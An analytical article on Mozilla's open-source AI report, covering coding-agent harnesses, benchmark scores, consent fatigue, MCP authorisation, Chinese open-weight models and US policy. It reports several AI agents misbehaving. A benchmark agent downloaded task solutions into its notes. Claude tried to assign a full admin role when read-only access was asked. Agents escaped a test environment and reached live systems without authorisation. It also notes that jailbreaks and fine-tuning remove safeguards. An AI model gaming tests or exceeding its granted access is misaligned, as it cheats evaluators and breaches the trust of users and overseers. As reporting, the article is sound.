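Mozilla's argument is about power as well as performance. If several models are good enough for a job, the company that supplies the harness decides which one customers use, what data it can access and what it may do unsupervised. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* similarly argues that as models become interchangeable, competition moves to context, the information a model works with.

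Krikorian worries most about memory, and said in an interview for Artifacts' *Open it up* that someone who switches to Claude after a week with ChatGPT is "talking to an amnesiac", because all the context stays with the old supplier. Downloadable weights don't solve this problem. A company could replace a closed model with an open one in an afternoon and still lose a year of notes if those notes belong to the harness's owner.

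Control of coding harnesses already looks concentrated. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub to coding agents as of 1 December, 83% of them to Claude Code. The index counts different things for different agents, such as single saved changes for some and whole proposals for others, so 83% is not a market share. It also misses private code and agents that leave no signature.

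### The 22-point gap

Shrivastava's account of the first edition does not name the harnesses, but judging by the scores, they are probably ForgeCode and Claude Code. The benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the test on which Kimi K3 and Sol almost tied. Tensorlake's *ForgeCode* (2026) describes ForgeCode as an open source coding agent. It scored 79.8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Code scored 58.0% with the same model, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). The difference is 21.8 points.

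ForgeCode originally scored 81.8%. Its agent starts each task by writing a file of notes for the model, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The benchmark's team changed the scores for those runs to zero, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*. This probably explains the two-point drop, but ForgeCode kept most of its lead.

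The test itself was a bigger problem. On 6 May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had broken because outside software had changed, and others didn't allow enough computing resources for a valid solution. In one task, the instructions specified one database language while the tests required another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the repairs, more than any other pairing shown.

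If Claude Code's gain started from 58.0%, it would have scored about 70% on the repaired test. ForgeCode's lead would then have been about 10 points if the repairs didn't help it, and more if they did. ForgeCode would probably still have been ahead, since *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed after the repairs.

### How the lab's tool caught up

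Shrivastava says the lab then tuned its harness to its latest model and overtook the best outside alternative within two months. This probably refers to Claude Code with Fable 5, which scored 83.1% on 17 June, 51 days after the date Codesota gives for ForgeCode's score. But Claude Code's result is from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and ForgeCode does not appear on that version's leaderboard. The two scores therefore come from different models and tests as well as different harnesses.

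These two changes could explain nearly all of Claude Code's improvement. The repairs would have raised its score from 58% to about 70%, leaving 13 points unexplained. Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness, gained 14.3 points on version 2.1 when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.7, without any tuning by Anthropic. Anthropic may well have improved Claude Code during those weeks, but that isn't needed to explain the scores.

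Six models on the same leaderboard ran in both their developer's harness and Terminus 2, which allows a fairer test of whether it helps to own both the model and the harness.

| Model | Developer's harness | Score | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (OpenAI) | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
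| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI (Google) | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI (Google) | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The developer's harness did better in five of the six pairs, but usually by only a few points. The leaderboard gives each score a margin of error of two to three points, so the smaller differences could be chance. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse with Google's own harness than with an outside one. Terminus 2 may also be easier to beat than a specialist product. On the old test with a Claude Opus model, it scored almost 19 points below ForgeCode, according to Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*.

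These results modestly support Mozilla's conclusion that a company gains by controlling both the model and the harness. They don't show whether independent harnesses can keep up, and the lead may have changed again. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Copilot Fusion first on Terminal-Bench 4.1 with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. Copilot is Microsoft's brand, and the name "Fusion" suggests a combination of several models, which would make it an independent harness.

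Developers of open models can also own both the model and the harness. AI Realist points out that Moonshot's score of 88.3 for Kimi K3 comes from its own harness, Kimi Code, and that K3 scored 85.0 when Artificial Analysis tested it in another. Moonshot's gain of 3.3 points from using its own harness is about the same as Anthropic's. A business that downloads K3 can also train the model to suit the harness the business uses, which customers of a closed model can do only if the supplier allows it.

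### Does the harness matter more than the model?

On the repaired test, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of harness. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Fable 5 added 13 or 14 points in either harness, while switching harnesses changed scores by at most 8.1 points.

The older test gives Mozilla more support. Tensorlake reports that ForgeCode originally scored 81.8% with both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so changing the model made no difference there, while changing the harness made a very large one. *How good is your harness?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separated the two effects statistically on the same version of the test. Choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses suited some models better than others. The analysis is careful, but it supports "as much" rather than "more", and its data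 predate the repairs.

The effect also appears outside programming. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% (16 tasks) in Codex and 7.9% (8 tasks) in ChatGPT, both OpenAI products. The counts are small, but a buyer who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may get quite different results.

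### The 93% approval rate

Mozilla says in its announcement that users approve AI agents' requests "by default up to 93% of the time", and blames "consent fatigue". The number almost certainly comes from Anthropic, which wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. The figure covers only one company's coding agent, so it doesn't show how office workers respond to agents that send emails or book travel.

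Mozilla also presents Anthropic's overall rate as an upper limit and says that users approve "by default", which Anthropic did not find. By August the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless, such as running a test. If 3 in every 100 requests deserve a refusal, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those three approves 97%. So does a developer who refuses three at random and probably lets all the bad ones through. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work.

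The rate also leaves out requests that never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and many users have set rules that automatically approve whole classes of commands. Some of the least careful users therefore don't count towards the 97%, while users who have pre-approved only routine commands see prompts that are riskier on average.

An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence of inattention. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with consent fatigue.

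The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, a product in which an AI classifier replaces most of the prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop during sessions, so Mozilla was probably right about consent fatigue, though the 93% figure didn't prove it.

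Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August, a month after Mozilla's first edition. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

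The switch supports Mozilla's argument about control more strongly than any benchmark score does. Anthropic changed who approves an agent's actions for a large group of users without changing the model. Users can switch back, but those who never change the settings now work under rules that Anthropic wrote.

### The Model Context Protocol

An agent that works with a company's calendar, files and accounts needs a connection to each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for these connections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed it, and it came out in November 2024. The owner of a service builds an MCP server, a small program that offers actions such as "find invoice" or "create event". Any harness that supports the protocol can then use the server, with an open or a closed model.

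According to Carey's account of Mozilla's report, monthly downloads of MCP's software kits grew from 2 million at the start to 97 million 16 months later, doubling about every three months. S5 Labs (2026) specifies that the 97 million combines the Python and TypeScript versions. As with Hugging Face, the downloads indicate rapid growth but don't measure the number of users. Carey also reports more than 10,000 active servers.

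In *MCP in Practice*, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues examined 2,874 MCP servers and found that the top ten had 45.7% of their GitHub stars. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a measure of usage, but if agents do depend on a few servers, a flaw in one could affect a great many agents.

Security researchers filed more than 30 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws) for MCP in the first eight weeks after the Linux Foundation began hosting it. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, or how many were in the standard itself rather than in programs built on it. A rise in reports can also mean that more people have started looking for them.

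### Proving identity and limiting actions

Carey reports Mozilla's view that MCP has largely solved authentication but not authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request. An accounting system might confirm that an agent is acting for Maria in finance. Authorisation determines what the agent may do for her, such as reading invoices but not paying them, or paying up to $500 without asking.

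Giving the agent all of Maria's permissions is risky, because an agent can misread a request that a colleague would understand. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control before the classifier stopped it. Checking the employee's identity would not have helped, because the employee was who they claimed to be and the agent had tried to grant too much access.

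Every harness can set its own limits, but Mozilla found no portable standard for them, so a company that moves from Claude Code to an open harness would have to rewrite its rules. There is also no agreed rule for when an agent may take a step that is hard to reverse, such as transferring money. Shrivastava suggests that this may hold back business trust more than benchmark scores do. Carey writes that only 21% of companies report mature frameworks for governing agents.

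Authentication may be less settled than Mozilla suggests. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026) describes organisations as defensive, partly because there is no unified process for asserting identity. It also calls for users to be able to set detailed, context-dependent limits.

A standard would make limits easier to move between harnesses, but someone would still have to interpret what users want. It is easy to write a rule against overwriting a project's history, but deciding whether "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, permits the agent to overwrite it takes judgement. Anthropic's classifier made mistakes in such cases.

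### Mozilla's own products

Mozilla's subsidiary Mozilla.ai sells or gives away several tools for this layer. Its home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*, lists Otari, which manages a company's traffic to different models, and mcpd, which manages MCP servers. Another tool, any-guardrail, gives developers a common way to use different safety filters. Krikorian told TIME that people "shouldn't be surprised" if Mozilla released a full harness within a few months, according to nocode.tech's *Mozilla Just Dropped the Definitive Open Source AI Report* (2026).

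Mozilla.ai also offers Octonous, an agent that carries out office tasks across a user's connected apps. Customers can choose which model it uses, which fits Mozilla's case against lock-in. Its main safeguard is that users review and approve each action before it runs, but Mozilla warns in its report that people stop paying attention to such prompts.

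## National policy and the safety of downloadable models

Nobody can switch off a model that users have already downloaded. Governments that fear losing access to foreign AI see this as the main benefit of open weights, while critics see it as the main danger because nobody can withdraw a harmful model either. Mozilla's July announcement covered only the benefit. The dispute peaked in Washington that month, and by December the US still had no general ban on Chinese open models.

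### Why Chinese companies release weights

Mozilla describes the rise of Chinese open models as deliberate industrial policy. According to Carey, its report cites the AI-Plus directive, in which China's cabinet, the State Council, promotes open releases as a way to win users abroad and rely less on American closed platforms. Shrivastava lists two further benefits from the report: developers around the world come to depend on Chinese models, and they run them on their own hardware, which partly offsets US limits on chip sales to China.

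There is good evidence that the policy exists. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating Chinese models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. It quotes a call by China's State Council for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how this could work, with wide use leading to improvements that attract more users.

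But government encouragement may not be why companies release open models. Dean Ball, who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a simpler explanation in a 17 July post about Kimi K3. He argued that Chinese labs choose openness because "they are behind" and know that few people would otherwise pay for their models (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*).

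Several facts fit this commercial explanation. The best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena in March was closed, which would be odd if Beijing required companies to release their best work. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot, so Moonshot evidently wants revenue as well as users. American companies also release weights without a state directive. Krikorian told Artifacts that Thinking Machines, the start-up behind the open model Inkling, plans to make money from infrastructure and uses the model to attract customers. Axios reports that Nvidia is betting that its open Nemotron models will increase demand for its chips.

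State support still matters because it lets companies keep prices low for longer. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. But The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises a Stanford brief, calls the government's role mixed and says that DeepSeek apparently made its breakthrough with little direct state support. Most likely, companies trailing the leaders released their weights to win users, and the state then decided the results were worth backing.

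The argument about chips is partly right, because Moonshot doesn't need any chips to serve a bank that runs K3 on its own servers or rents it from an American host. That helps a company that can't buy enough chips. But training also needs advanced chips, and publishing the weights doesn't reduce that need. Chinese companies also haven't acted as if saving computing power were their main aim. Xiaomi and Alibaba gave away trillions of tokens in the spring, presumably at their own expense.

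### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mozilla's example of the danger of relying on closed models is a US government order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement at length.

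Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept working. Mitchell links the order to worries about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The headline of The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links it more specifically to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

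On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to provide the models to foreigners. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the time between the order and the letter at 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the nineteenth day, so Mozilla's "about 20 days", as Shrivastava reports it, is a fair rounding. Mythos 5 had already returned for a group of US organisations with separate government approval.

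The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Few businesses that build on a model have reason to collect that information, so a similar order could again cut off far more people than it covers.

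The episode supports Mozilla's argument about dependence, but customers depended on the US government as much as on Anthropic. A better contract would not have helped, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order. Surman wrote at the end of June that the suspension had "unnerved governments and companies around the world". Foreign governments were probably most worried that selected American organisations regained access first.

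The practical damage was smaller than the political effect, because customers lost only Anthropic's newest models and could fall back on Opus 4.8. Krikorian recommends keeping an open model ready for production even when a product normally runs on a closed one. A second closed supplier would also have been enough in June, but not if an order had covered several American companies at once. An open model already on a business's own servers would have stayed available under either order.

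### What users of Chinese models still depend on

A company with a copy of K3 can keep using it, but it has no guarantee that Moonshot will release K3's successors. Models become outdated quickly, so a business that needs to keep up with its competitors will need the newer models too.

Those releases could stop. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines what such a change would mean for countries that want sovereign AI. Such a restriction would also weaken Mozilla's account of Beijing's policy, because a state that mainly wanted other countries to depend on it would have reason to keep releasing its best models.

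Some countries have already built national models on Chinese ones. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that five of the 23 national model projects with a known base model, or about 22%, used Alibaba's Qwen. The first was Singapore's SEA-LION. Two projects in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates followed in 2025. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American partners. Consensus Drift rightly says that five out of 23 is not a takeover, though one new project appeared each quarter in 2025.

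Censorship is a second problem. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models have refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or have repeated the official line. Users who have the weights can partly correct this. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer such questions and released the result. Unnoticed biases are harder to correct, and without the training data an auditor has to find them by testing the model's answers.

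The third issue is security. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models on average twelve times more vulnerable to jailbreaks than comparable US models, according to The Decoder. Criminals who run a model themselves hardly need a jailbreak, since they can retrain it. The finding matters more to a business that uses DeepSeek in a customer-service product, where a stranger might use a jailbreak to extract another customer's records. The business can add its own filters but must pay for and maintain them.

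The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove. The comparison works for price, because both products spread by being cheap and good enough. It works less well for spying, because a file of weights cannot send data to China by itself, and a company can run the model on a machine without an internet connection. The committees have a stronger argument about tracing. Anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, so a customer may not know it is there. The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents and briefings on their use of Chinese models, and concluded that much of the use across the economy is hard to track.

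Krikorian accepts part of this criticism. He told Artifacts that Mozilla's report is neither for nor against China, and that he sees a concentration risk both in the number of leading open models from China and in the main closed platforms all being American. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it only replaces one dependency with another.

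### Programmes in the EU, Canada and India

Mozilla said that the EU, Canada and India were backing open ecosystems with "real public investment". Press accounts of its report give large figures for all three, but most of the money is for computing power, which can run closed models just as well.

| Place | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion | A target for AI investment, mostly private |
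| European sovereignty summit | More than €12 billion | Investment and partnership commitments |
| Canada | $890 million | A sovereign AI supercomputer |
| India | Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) | The IndiaAI Mission, including cheap access to GPUs |

The first figure is the least reliable. Carey writes that the EU "has mobilised" €200 billion for AI infrastructure, but the European Commission announced that sum in February 2025 as a goal, with about three quarters to come from private investors. The second figure, from SiliconANGLE (2026), is for pledges at a summit that the French and German leaders hosted in Berlin in November 2025.

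SiliconANGLE also gives an example of the current limits of European independence. Mistral, the French developer of open models, borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, to build a data centre outside Paris that will contain 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. Europeans can keep control of the building and the models, but they still need American chips.

Europe also supports openness through its rules. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties, such as supplying technical documentation, if the model has a free and open licence and is not powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". K3 would probably meet neither condition, so the exemption helps small models more than the ones that represent the open side in Mozilla's charts.

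Procurement could matter more than either, because governments buy a great deal of software. Surman reports that the EU plans purchasing guidelines that favour open source. In *The EU Open Source Policy*, Muto (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such guidelines will work. European ministers endorsed open technology in Malmö in 2009, Tallinn in 2017 and Berlin in 2020. Italy, France and the Netherlands each adopted some version of "open, unless", a rule that officials should choose open source unless they have a good reason not to, but Muto complains that officials kept finding reasons not to. A study of 16 digitally advanced countries for the Danish government found that almost all had open source policies, but that the results were very uneven.

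Carey says Canada's $890 million supercomputer is explicitly meant to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains, but doesn't specify whether the figure is in Canadian dollars. Surman says the country's national AI strategy prioritizes developing open-source AI, which is closer to what Mozilla wants.

India has concentrated on access to hardware. According to Shrivastava, approved suppliers offer 38,231 GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission at about Rs 65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, about 40% below the market rate. That implies a market rate of about Rs 108. If the government pays the difference, running every GPU for a year would cost it about Rs 1,450 crore, or 14% of the mission's budget, so the figures are at least consistent with one another. The mission also plans 600 data laboratories.

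Subsidising GPUs doesn't guarantee that Indian start-ups will use Indian models. India has 13.6% of DeepSeek's monthly active users, more than any country except China. A start-up could rent subsidised GPUs to run a Chinese model, and would then depend on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones.

### The 47 countries

Mozilla's announcement also says that 47 countries "now restrict foreign processing for critical workloads", but it names no source. Open Source For You repeats the number without one. No public count matches that number.

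The number depends on what counts as a restriction. Some countries require companies to store a copy of certain data at home but let them process it anywhere, while others ban transfers abroad only for health or banking records. A broad count would be higher than Mozilla's, since ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, had already found 62 countries with data-localisation rules. A narrower list gives a lower number, such as the 12 country-level headings on data localisation that Geist (2026) found in the US government's 2025 report on trade barriers. Coverage of the topic expanded rapidly in the 2026 edition.

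Mozilla may have used a definition between these. If it counted the EU's 27 members separately for rules they share, the EU could account for more than half of the total. Until Mozilla publishes the list, the claim supports only the general point that many governments limit where some data may go. Such limits don't necessarily favour open models, because an American company can satisfy many of them by running a closed model in a local data centre.

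### The safety objection

Critics of open weights ask what a developer can do after discovering that a model is dangerous. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline as soon as the order came, but Moonshot can't do the same with K3 because other people have copies on their own machines. The technology industry's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

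Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for working malware, using examples of good answers and refusals. Anyone with the weights can undo much of that training by fine-tuning the model on examples where it complies. The House Homeland Security Committee says this costs a few thousand dollars in computing for a leading model from Zhipu (Z.ai).

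Closed models are also easier to monitor. Requests to a closed model pass through its owner's servers, where the owner can look for signs of an attack, block requests and close accounts. A company that hosts an open model could do this too, but criminals can choose a careless host, or run the model themselves so that nobody else sees their requests.

In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report cites this finding without naming the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu. It also cites the US standards agency NIST, which has less of a stake and judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model so far at cyber tasks.

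The House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six, and Barry's cyber index, which covers a wider range of tests, put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The exact lag matters less than what happens when it ends. By holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders a useful but necessarily temporary period of some months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download an equivalent model.

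In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to the public reports that the House committees cite, the attackers used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that an open model can be part of a serious attack, but not whether the attackers would have failed with a different model.

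Broader evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which in November reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combine automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the critics' claims about the amount of misuse more than their claims about its severity. The resold access also shows that closed suppliers don't keep all criminals out.

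### Ball on Kimi K3

Ball's comments on K3 became the best-known statement of the case against open weights, though they were fairly mild on safety. He thought K3 was very good, about level with the best public models of early 2026 at coding, and did not believe that copying from American models could explain its quality. He said he "might be fine" with the "marginal risk" of releasing a model like K3, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. He was surprised that the Chinese state was fine with it. He also called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and suggested that Chinese labs like them partly for that reason.

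Ball's stronger objection was that open models discourage investment in AI and would eventually leave the state to provide it as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". Dellinger suspected that Ball was mainly worried about OpenAI's profits. Ball's employer did have an interest, but that doesn't settle whether he was right about investment. His prediction is also separate from the safety question, because a perfectly safe open model could reduce the profits of closed ones just as much.

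Open Source For You reported that unnamed critics thought the first edition of Mozilla's report minimised the safety risks of downloadable models. This is a fair criticism of the July announcement, which warns about weak guardrails around AI agents but never mentions that criminals can download a model and remove its safeguards. Krikorian answered the safety argument at length two weeks later.

### Krikorian's reply

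In his reply of 31 July, Krikorian returned to a warning that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Congress three years earlier. Amodei had said advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access once the weights are public. Krikorian replied that revocation is part of a supplier's contract, so it works only on that supplier's customers, and the people Amodei feared "were never customers". Most of the labs that release the strongest open models are beyond the US government's reach anyway, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

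This is a strong argument that a US ban wouldn't remove open models from the world, but a weaker defence of releasing new ones. The existence of two million models, most of them small, doesn't make a new one harmless if it can do something they can't. Krikorian's claim about customers is also too sweeping. The British agency found attackers using resold access to models, and a supplier can close such an account if it detects it.

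Krikorian also argued that the harness, the software around the model, matters more than the model itself. Two developers can use the same open model, one to run telephone scams and the other to offer advice from nurses, and the harness accounts for the difference between the products. But it doesn't help with safety when a criminal writes it. Stopping a scammer requires safeguards the scammer doesn't control, such as checks on a supplier's servers or refusals trained into the model, and the scammer can remove those refusals if the model's weights are open.

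He made a better case in his interview with Artifacts. He said a ban would not stop bad actors but would stop many other people from experimenting with open models, leaving them "blind to it until a breach happens". If companies accept that attackers have these models, they can build filters and detection tools by studying the same ones.

### Audit, defence and dispersed power

The industry letter, which Mozilla signed, makes three arguments. Outsiders can examine open models for flaws, whereas a closed model can fail in ways they can't detect. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to simulate attacks. And if a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure.

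The argument that audits make open models safer is only partly convincing. Researchers with the weights can run any test they like, look at a model's internal workings and publish what they find without its owner's permission. But they lack the training data and code that would explain many of its flaws. Audits also help less than they do with ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer releases a fix and most users install it. The developer of an open model can release a fix too, but people who prefer the flawed version can keep using the copies they have.

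The events of June helped the letter's case on defence. A closed supplier can give its strongest model to selected defenders first and keep it from attackers, which is safer as long as the arrangement lasts. But during the suspension, government-approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. A hospital or power company elsewhere had no assurance of access, and such organisations may be safer running a somewhat weaker model on their own servers.

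Recent accidents also support the claim that closed models carry risks of their own, since keeping the weights private didn't prevent harm. According to Artifacts, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems. Nvidia led the formation of an Open Secure AI Alliance in response to the first incident, with Mozilla as a member. The accidents don't show that publishing the same models' weights would have been safer.

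The argument about power is harder to test, because it depends on which danger seems worse. Open weights reduce any one company or government's control over AI, including control that might prevent a catastrophe. People who mainly fear terrorists or criminals with advanced models will want a few accountable suppliers, while those who mainly fear abuse by the suppliers, or by the governments with authority over them, will want many. For models at K3's level, the evidence of 2026 favours openness with better defences, since most of the known attacks were preventable. That judgement could change if a model helps people cause harm that ordinary precautions can't stop.

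### The debate over a US ban

The Trump administration had considered restrictions well before K3. In 2025, the Commerce Department examined whether to add several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations. On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that officials were again considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, all short of an outright ban. Dellinger adds that Trump had reportedly considered an executive order to hold American companies responsible for risks from Chinese models they host.

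Ball had predicted something similar three days earlier. He wrote that the government would only need to warn that there "may be backdoors in Chinese AI models", because the legal risk would make every regulated business avoid them. Such a warning would probably deter banks and hospitals, whether or not it was accurate. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, attacked Ball's position and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

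The Entity List would probably have less effect than either side assumed. ChinaTechNews says a listing would effectively block American access to a lab's technology without a licence. But Vercel's customers were using Zhipu's models even though Zhipu was already on the list. The list mainly controls what Americans may supply to a company, and downloading a public file supplies nothing to it. A listing might still deter cautious customers and prevent direct payments to the lab.

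In September, Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reached the compatible conclusion that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips and cloud services are obvious candidates because weights are useless without a computer to run them.

The industry letter came out on 24 July with 35 signatories, including Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The list later grew to more than 250 organisations, including Google, Meta and Ball's employer, OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether the companies meant it. The letter does not mention China. In it, the signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help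 American developers with computing power and shared training resources.

Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks rent those models out. DoorDash, another signatory, was one of the three companies the House committees were investigating over their use of Chinese models. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, but accepts targeted action against unlawful copying. The subject is sensitive because the House committees say federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

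The other response to Chinese models was to compete with them. Meta released a new open-weight model on 10 August and promised more. It had done more than any other American company to popularise open weights with Llama, but its later flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. Mozilla's September edition says that "a major US lab returned to open weights", which must refer to Meta. The release gave American businesses an alternative to Chinese models and made it awkward for Washington to treat open weights as a Chinese threat. But it did little to shift usage away from Chinese models, which continued to gain share on OpenRouter through the autumn.

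Mozilla's introduction to the same edition says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". That was true of an outright ban, but it overstates how settled the matter was. In August, the Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) still described block-lists and executive orders as under consideration. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the House committees used in their investigation.

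*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described the US response as of mid-October as a combination of purchasing bans, support for American open models and technical defences by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning. The government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List over it.

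The House report of November took the same approach. It recommends building an American alternative, identifying which models American organisations run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies on lasting rules. None of these headings calls for a general ban. Of these measures, a requirement to disclose which model a product contains would probably help customers most, because it would help them judge the risk whichever country the model came from.

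In early December, American companies could still download Chinese models and publish their own, as Amazon did with Ergo on December 1. The restrictions in force applied mainly to government buyers. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open weights could be carried out. Such a ban almost certainly could not be enforced for models that people have already downloaded. The government could more realistically make it harder for American companies to host or sell future Chinese models.
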